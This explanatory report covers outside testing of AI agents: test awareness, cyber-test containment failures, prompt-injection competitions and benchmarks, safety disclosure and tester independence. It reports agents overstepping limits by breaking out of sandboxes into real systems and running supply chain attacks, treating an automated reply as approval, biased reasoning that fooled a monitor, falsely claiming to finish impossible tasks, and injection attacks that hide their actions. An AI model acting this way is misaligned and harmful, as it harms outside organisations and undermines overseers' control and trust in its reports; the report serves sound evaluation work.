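More realistic tests should help, but removing every clue is hard. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. An invoice test has similar giveaways, such as a company with no old email, or with suppliers that all opened accounts on the same day.

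Testers with access to the model's reasoning can also compare runs with and without signs of test awareness, though even this could become less useful. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about the test environment and misbehaved fairly openly. The openness somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might worry more if a later model showed far fewer problems, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

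### Reporting the result

A reader needs enough detail to tell what the score applies to. OpenAI recommends that reports give the claim, the kind of tasks, the exact system and its safeguards, the harness, the budget, and the checks for problems such as cheating and awareness of being tested. They should also explain how any confirmed cases changed the score. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example because it gives all three estimates and explains why METR trusts none of them.

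To act on a report that the invoice agent "passed 98% of tests," the company also needs to know whether the failures were payments to fraudsters or unpaid bills, whether its own payment monitor was on during the tests, and which model version the tester used.

### Keeping the test contained

Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, which UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. The sandbox is especially important in capability tests, because the tester has often switched off the other safeguards. In several cyber tests in 2026, agents still acted on systems belonging to people uninvolved in the test.

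| Test | How agents got online | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, several developers' models | The institute allowed it | Attempts to deceive real people and plant malicious code, with no real-world harm found |
| Irregular, Anthropic's models | Misconfiguration | Unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents |
| Irregular, OpenAI's models | Misconfiguration | Unauthorised access to a real website |
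| OpenAI, internal | Agents broke through the isolation | Intrusions at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own research systems |
| Meta | Testing error | A model exploited a weakness at another company |

The Meta case comes from Scientific American, and the rest come from the organisations' own accounts. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July, with seven models. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test. The most serious was the attempt, described earlier, to get malicious code into an open-source project, which a maintainer refused. General security monitoring flagged the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

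Nine of the 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. This rate is not an estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere. One agent left public notes that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

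Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The testing firm Irregular had built the test environments. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six with break-ins. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Staff reading a random 1,000 of the runs would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

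Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation in its reasoning. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It had rerun the models from points in the original records with the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model continue. A tester who finds an agent writing "this is only a test" should therefore check whether the agent would act differently without that belief.

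A tester should check that each task is solvable and let the agent report that it is stuck. Otherwise, an agent with an impossible task and no accepted way to give up may keep looking for solutions in places it shouldn't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal cyber test in July in which agents running on OpenAI's own models got around their isolation, shared discoveries and broke into dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtaining some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though customer data was unaffected. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

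Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Monitoring would have shortened several of the incidents, but someone also has to understand what it finds. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting online, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. Monitors can also be misled. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old records, one type that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

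UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), by October 1 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its work. In August, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions with outside testers.

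These fixes are hard to get right the first time. OpenAI reduced its models' routes to the internet after July, but in September an agent in training still got out and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company then had its own agents attack the remaining connections, and they found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training the company's frontier models with no live internet access and continually using its strongest models to look for ways out.

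Cutting off the internet also makes a test less realistic, and UK AISI had good reason to allow access. A tester can recover some realism by supplying tools in advance or copying the websites an agent is likely to need. For an invoice test, the payment system must have no connection to a bank, and the tester should own the fake supplier's web address. In Irregular's tests of Claude and of OpenAI's models, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the agents attacked.

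### Time, staff and money

In 2024, UK AISI estimated that an automated test takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests that add manual work, such as some expert attacks, take one to two weeks, and the most thorough take several weeks. These times assume that the tasks already exist. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports that building its first sets of tests took thousands of hours.

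Broader assessments take longer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one risk assessment exercise that ran from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents has an initial term of eight weeks, which METR and Anthropic can extend. Individual runs can also be slow. Those in the Anthropic incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

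None of these accounts gives a price, so the figures here are rough estimates. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks ten times each, using 10 million tokens a run at an assumed $5 per million tokens. The computing costs $50,000. Reading all 1,000 trajectories for half an hour each, at $100 an hour, costs another $50,000. Raising the token budget to 100 million a run could increase the computing bill to $500,000, so a tester might use the larger budget only on tasks where the result still seems to depend on it. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves computing by stopping tests once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

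A test of the invoice agent would be much cheaper to run. At the same price per token, 400 runs of 200,000 tokens each would cost $400, and someone could read the records in about 33 hours at five minutes each. Most of the work would be building a convincing copy of the company's mail, supplier records and payment system. The company could reuse the copy whenever it changed the model.

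## What have outside tests of agents found, and how many agents have had one?

In the largest recent public test of agents, attackers got every model to carry out a harmful instruction at least once. Attackers' success rates in this and other outside tests range from less than 1% to more than half, depending on the model, the attacker and the task. There is much less evidence about the finished products that companies buy. In a survey of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025, only three had documented third-party testing.

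Many of these tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working for someone else. A fraudster could try this on the invoice agent by adding the line "Skip the phone call" to a bill.

### The joint exercise in nine languages

The government institutes published their joint exercise earlier, in July 2025, and did not name the models. In the part on data leaks and fraud, Seah and colleagues gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. The tasks were in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

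The agents passed about 40% of the English tasks. One model reached about 57% in its best language and the other about 35%. For a few combinations of model and risk, the pass rate reached 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier test of conversations. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that models are less safe as agents. The agents did slightly better in English than in the other languages overall, but worse than in some of them on particular risks, so a company can't treat an English result as the best case.

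Refusing the harmless part of a task also counted as a failure, so these rates do not mean that the agents leaked data or helped a fraudster 60% of the time. To expose the models' own weaknesses, the institutes also used a simple harness with few safeguards.

The AI judges disagreed with human readers about a quarter of the time, which could distort these results. Suppose people pass 40 of 100 trajectories, and a judge passes those 40 plus 23 that people failed. The measured pass rate would be 63% instead of 40%. Real judges also fail some trajectories that people pass, which would narrow the gap, but the error could still be larger than the difference between two languages or two models.

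In the cyber part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking puzzles, mainly to learn which settings change the scores. One model became less accurate when they made its output more random, while the other hardly changed, so a tester who used one setting for both could have misjudged the gap between them.

### A public competition to hijack agents

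*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The security company Gray Swan ran it, and UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. Across 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent email, and an attacker tries to make it mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

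About 3.2% of the hijacking attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as email and shopping accounts were easier to hijack (4.8%) than those that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). More capable models had slightly lower rates, but this could be due to chance.

The 0.5% success rate makes Opus 4.5 look safer than it was, because the attempts include beginners' failures and experts' early drafts. Over about 12,000 attempts, participants beat the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. Successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when the researchers reran them on the same model. An attacker may therefore need hundreds of attempts to find an attack that works, but can then expect it to work often.

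The rates are also lower because an attack counts only if the agent hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5% rate. The 16% matters more for a payment agent, since the money leaves the account whether or not the agent hides the transfer. Human review depends more on the concealment rate, because a user who sees a normal summary has no reason to flag anything.

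Attacks that had beaten the strongest model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models in the competition, while none of the attacks collected from one of the weakest, Qwen3 VL, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who replays attacks from a weak model on a strong one will therefore make the strong model look safer than it is. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so switching to another vendor's model may not stop an attack.

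An earlier competition, in 2025, covered 22 models and 44 scenarios and had a higher average success rate of 12.7%, according to The Decoder. The two competitions used different tasks, so the drop to 3.2% is not a reliable measure of progress.

### What newer models score

Gray Swan also has a benchmark of prompt injections, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for models available in July 2026.

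| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given | 43.9% |

Anthropic published this comparison and its own model ranked first, but the benchmark came from outside the company. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the same kind of test. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, so a newer model is not necessarily much harder to hijack.

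Stronger attackers would probably raise all of these rates. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models and tested it in a copy of the public competition's set-up. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI ran this test itself, but the result suggests that a competition between people can miss most of the weaknesses an automated attacker would find.

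### Government tests of a product and its safeguards

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent and found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI.

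Testing the model alone would have missed the two vulnerabilities, because they were conventional software flaws in the product around it. The test is therefore more informative than most model benchmarks for a company choosing an agent, although the 50% figure applies to one skilled team's attack on one version. OpenAI presents the work as an example of outside testers helping it find and fix weaknesses.

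In an earlier evaluation, which it cites in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI also found that agents built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier to hijack than those built on leading US models. In some cases, attackers got the DeepSeek agents to send phishing emails, run malware or give away users' login details.

UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop the attack mentioned earlier, which worked on all the malicious cyber requests supplied for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity attack from separate outside campaigns, which is encouraging but does not establish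 that it would have stopped UK AISI's attack.

Two newer models have done well in a simpler test. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a security non-profit, describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one subject. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques and tested models rather than agents, so GPT-5.6 Sol could still be vulnerable to an attack like the one UK AISI found on GPT-5.5.

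### What agents do without an attacker

Some outside tests look for harm that the agent causes on its own. In September 2026, UK AISI reported on simulated security tests where agents could attack software outside the scope of their task. It counted supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

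The article does not give the number of runs, but the percentages would fit 14, 3 and 0 attacks in 48 runs per model. If so, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not due to chance. But GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 6%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate.

UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, and the models may have detected that they were in a simulation. But similar behaviour has also occurred on the real internet, in UK AISI's July incident. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 out-of-scope actions in that incident.

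GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company whose agent asks for approval should therefore set requests to be denied when nobody is there to respond.

Apollo Research tested whether agents lie about their work. Given an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of this kind, so the problem may be limited to certain tasks. An invoice agent that did the same could report calling a supplier when it hadn't, and an employee who read only its summary would believe it.

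The newest test measures what agents can do in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. UK AISI published the results on December 1, 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

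The models' safeguards and one important Windows protection were off, and no security team was there to respond. A mistake in the network also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The result is still a large advance on GPT-5.5, which in April completed a less well-defended network in one of ten attempts. A company relying on an outside test should check how many models the vendor has released since.

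### What a test rate means for a deployed product

If the invoice agent reads 10,000 emails a month from outside the company, and one in 1,000 contains an attack as good as those in Gray Swan's benchmark, it faces ten attacks a month. At a 0.2% success rate, one would succeed about every four years, and at 3.1%, about every three months. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, and most real attacks are probably cruder than the benchmark's, but the company can repeat the calculation with its own numbers.

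The company also has to allow for attackers who keep trying. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 3.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 38% of the time. The measured figure is 20%, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and in others almost every attack fails. The company therefore can't calculate the risk from repeated attempts using only the single-attempt rate, and should ask the tester to measure both.

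Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, varied with the task and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that attacks never succeeded in a coding setting. When the agent operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that relied on the coding result alone would have badly underestimated the risk of connecting the agent to a web browser.

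Testing an agent without its product's safeguards can also overstate the product's risk. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without the protections in its auto mode and in none of 129 scenarios with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Auto mode checks risky actions with a classifier and scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions. A customer who uses the same model in their own harness may have neither protection.

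A zero attack success rate can be misleading if the attacks in the test aren't adapted to the product. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Code's auto mode, and no attack succeeded. A security researcher then designed an attack for that product that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

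Tests can also exaggerate the risk. In the public competition, attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause. A criminal emailing the invoice agent would have to guess much of this. Most models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to fool. The one model the researchers later tested both ways resisted slightly more attacks with reasoning on.

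Agents may be more vulnerable within a single turn than the rates from Dziemian and colleagues indicate. They call these rates an upper limit, but GPT-Red's 84% suggests their attackers were not the best available. The rates are more useful for comparing models under the same attacks than for predicting how often a particular product will fail.

### How many agents have had an outside test?

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. They chose general-purpose products that could take several actions without step-by-step instructions and that had many users or a large company behind them. The 30 include ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, the browser Perplexity Comet and business platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

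The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, eight of them about safety, such as whether the developer publishes test results or isolates the agent from other systems. They found no information for more than half of the safety entries.

| Kind of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
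| Chat and coding agents | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The invoice agent would probably run on a business platform, the kind with the least public information. These platforms often leave safeguards to the customer, so the company that sets up the agent may be the only one able to test it as a whole.

Only four of the 30 agents had a safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine had published scores for how well they performed tasks, so some developers had measured their agents' abilities without publishing a comparable safety test.

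The Index documents third-party testing of three agents: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex. It found no information on such testing for 23 others. The remaining four fit neither group, perhaps because their developers disclosed too little. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, had an outside security test, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results.

Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which outsiders have tested. Those tests give customers some reassurance, but the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent show why they can't replace a test of the product. A business platform adds its own tools, memory and permissions, and a hijacked agent does its damage through these.

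Disclosures since the Index's cut-off mostly concern the same few developers. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 reports outside tests by CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research and Irregular. Anthropic has published results from outside tests of Claude Code's auto mode. UK AISI also lists a 2026 assessment, made jointly with CAISI, of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. That assessment did not establish whether the agent product from Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, is safe. Moonshot had public information for only one of the eight safety entries in the Index. These disclosures add to what outsiders know about leading models, but do not show that many more of the 30 products have been tested externally.

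The count of three is a minimum. Staufer and colleagues used only public material, mostly in English and Mandarin, and recorded "none found" when they saw no evidence of a test, which doesn't mean the developer confirmed there was none. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. A developer may keep a test private because the report describes weaknesses the developer has not fixed, or because its contract with the tester requires secrecy. OpenAI published its account of CAISI's July 2025 test in September, so a survey in August could have missed it.

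However, the Index covers prominent products, many of them from large companies that can afford outside testers and have a reputation to protect. Smaller agents and those that companies build for their own use may well be less likely to have had any outside test.

A company considering one of the 23 agents can ask the vendor to share a test report in confidence. If the vendor will not share one, the company should plan as if nobody has tested the agent.

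## How independent are outside testers, and what may they see?

A vendor that shares an outside test report has usually chosen the tester, decided what the tester could see and kept some say over what the tester could publish. Readers need to know these terms to judge the report. The terms became more generous in 2026, at least for METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon tests, but METR's access still depends on the companies it assesses.

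### What each level of access is good for

| Access | What a tester can check | Main risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the protections that customers get withstand attack | Publicity for a flaw before anyone has fixed it |
| Model with the filters off | What the model does unaided, and how much the filters add | Harm to outsiders during the test |
| Model trained not to refuse | The most dangerous help the model could give | A thief would get a model that answers anything |
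| Reasoning traces | Whether the model suspects a test or underperforms on purpose | Competitors could train their own models on the traces |
| Internal documents and records | Whether the evidence supports the public safety claims | Leaks of trade secrets, customer data or security weaknesses |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedures | Leaks, and the time of busy staff |

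Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time with the filters off and 2% with them on. The filters then stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A tester who sees only the public product can measure the 2% but cannot tell how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the filters. A customer who runs the same model without the filters needs to know this, because they would face the 20% rate.

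OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biology experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. The experts tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice or an expert.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests show that testing a model without its safeguards can harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to a failure of operational security. Developers therefore have good reason to demand strict security from anyone who gets a model without its safeguards, although this favours large, established testers over small ones.

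Internal documents can reveal things that no test of a model would. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but a reader could easily have inferred a speedup of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

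An outside review can also help before the reviewer reads anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found the transcripts while gathering records to share with METR.

A tester may get one kind of access without the others. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it wanted to know how dangerous someone could make them by further training. Few outside groups could test this, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results. OpenAI changed the final procedure on their advice and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The reviewers could find flaws in the experiment but had to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened in it.

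### Money, choice and the right to publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but a paid tester may still hope for another contract.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and relies on donations. However, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that AI companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donors could pay for the tokens instead, but METR could not buy access to an unreleased model if a company withdrew it.

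The choice of tester matters most when the company also controls publication. Suppose a weak product has a 30% chance of passing any one honest test. If the vendor commissions five separate tests and publishes only the best result, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. The public learns very little from that pass, even though every tester was honest. A public register of all commissioned tests, including unpublished ones, would largely solve this.

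Advance notice of a test lets a developer fix faults or adjust the configuration before the tester arrives. Such notice is hard to avoid with an unreleased model, but a tester can later buy the product through an ordinary account and check whether it behaves the same way. Notice before the results are published is easier to justify because the developer may spot a factual error or a dangerous detail, but it also gives the developer time to argue for softer wording.

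Personal ties can influence a tester even without a contract. During METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company offered a job to one of the report's co-authors. The co-author declined, and METR's updated policy would require recusal in such a case, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). No METR employee held Anthropic equity at the time, but METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

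*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too closely tied to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay also compares METR with financial auditors, whose rules would generally disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people they audit. The comparison is fair, although applying that standard immediately would exclude many of the people who know how to assess these systems. Recusal and disclosure are weaker protections that METR can use now.

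### Terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with testers in November 2025. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* summarises the three levels of outside access that Anthropic set out in October 2026. The clearest public terms for Google come from a pilot that METR ran with four companies.

| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | What can the company remove? |
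|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, contract excerpts | Yes, by withholding written approval | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models |
| Anthropic, narrow reviews | Yes | Anything, since the tester needs permission |
| Anthropic, middle level | No | Not given |
| Anthropic, employee-level access | No | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
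| Google, in METR's pilot | No, but it could leave before approving the use of its information | Any non-public information about itself |

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the main excerpt on publication requires its written approval without limiting its reasons for refusing. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester bound by it might be unable to tell readers what it had agreed to. A third ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except those covering trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research that uses only a publicly released version. These excerpts are a year old, and testers such as METR have since obtained better terms for particular projects.

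SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is one of the groups that do narrow reviews at Anthropic and need permission to publish. METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-level access. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may also explain publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

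Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out requirements for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. Publishing each evaluator's full terms would help readers more than a general description of three levels, because an "independent evaluator" may or may not need permission to publish.

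### The four-company pilot

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR investigated whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

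METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, asking what harm the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether the safeguards would let them succeed. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected this limitation to offer substantially less protection within months as the models improved.

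METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. They had no right to approve the public report itself, but received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR says this gave it more editorial independence than it had in earlier engagements, some of which required the company's approval.

The companies could still withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, though a customer choosing between them would have wanted those comparisons.

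METR says it made these choices because it needs good working relationships. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows a lasting weakness of voluntary testing, since a company needs METR's report less than METR needs the company's models. METR hoped to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It could reduce the problem by announcing at the start who has joined, so that a withdrawal would be visible.

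### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments since 2025. Its first review covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both organizations revised their documents as a result. In early 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

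The next review was harsher. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That conclusion does not mean that the risk was high.

### The October 2026 review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim in the August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

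Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from the forms of misalignment it knew about.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It may therefore not reach the same conclusion about a more capable model, even if nothing else at the company gets worse.

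METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A verdict of "low risk" offers little reassurance if the methods would probably produce it even when the risk was high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they would produce it 90% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should still put it at about 16% after reading the verdict.

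Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since an attacker could use a description of what monitors miss. A company can still give the public a more accurate picture by stating how often its monitors failed, even if it keeps the details of the failures secret.

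METR's review of Anthropic's risk report had narrow access and weak formal independence. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate public criticism of its safety case, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a finding that threatened a product launch.

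### More access and less published evidence

Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper investigation. Four researchers had spent about 11 weeks using internal data and staff interviews to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

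Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The October review relied on a single document and was published without redactions. The November study had far better access, but readers could check less of it. This will often happen, because companies most want to keep secret the evidence that only a trusted insider can see.

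ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the response of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. This is a serious argument for hiding a research technique, but it applies less well to a measurement, because knowing how much faster a company has become does not reveal how it did so.

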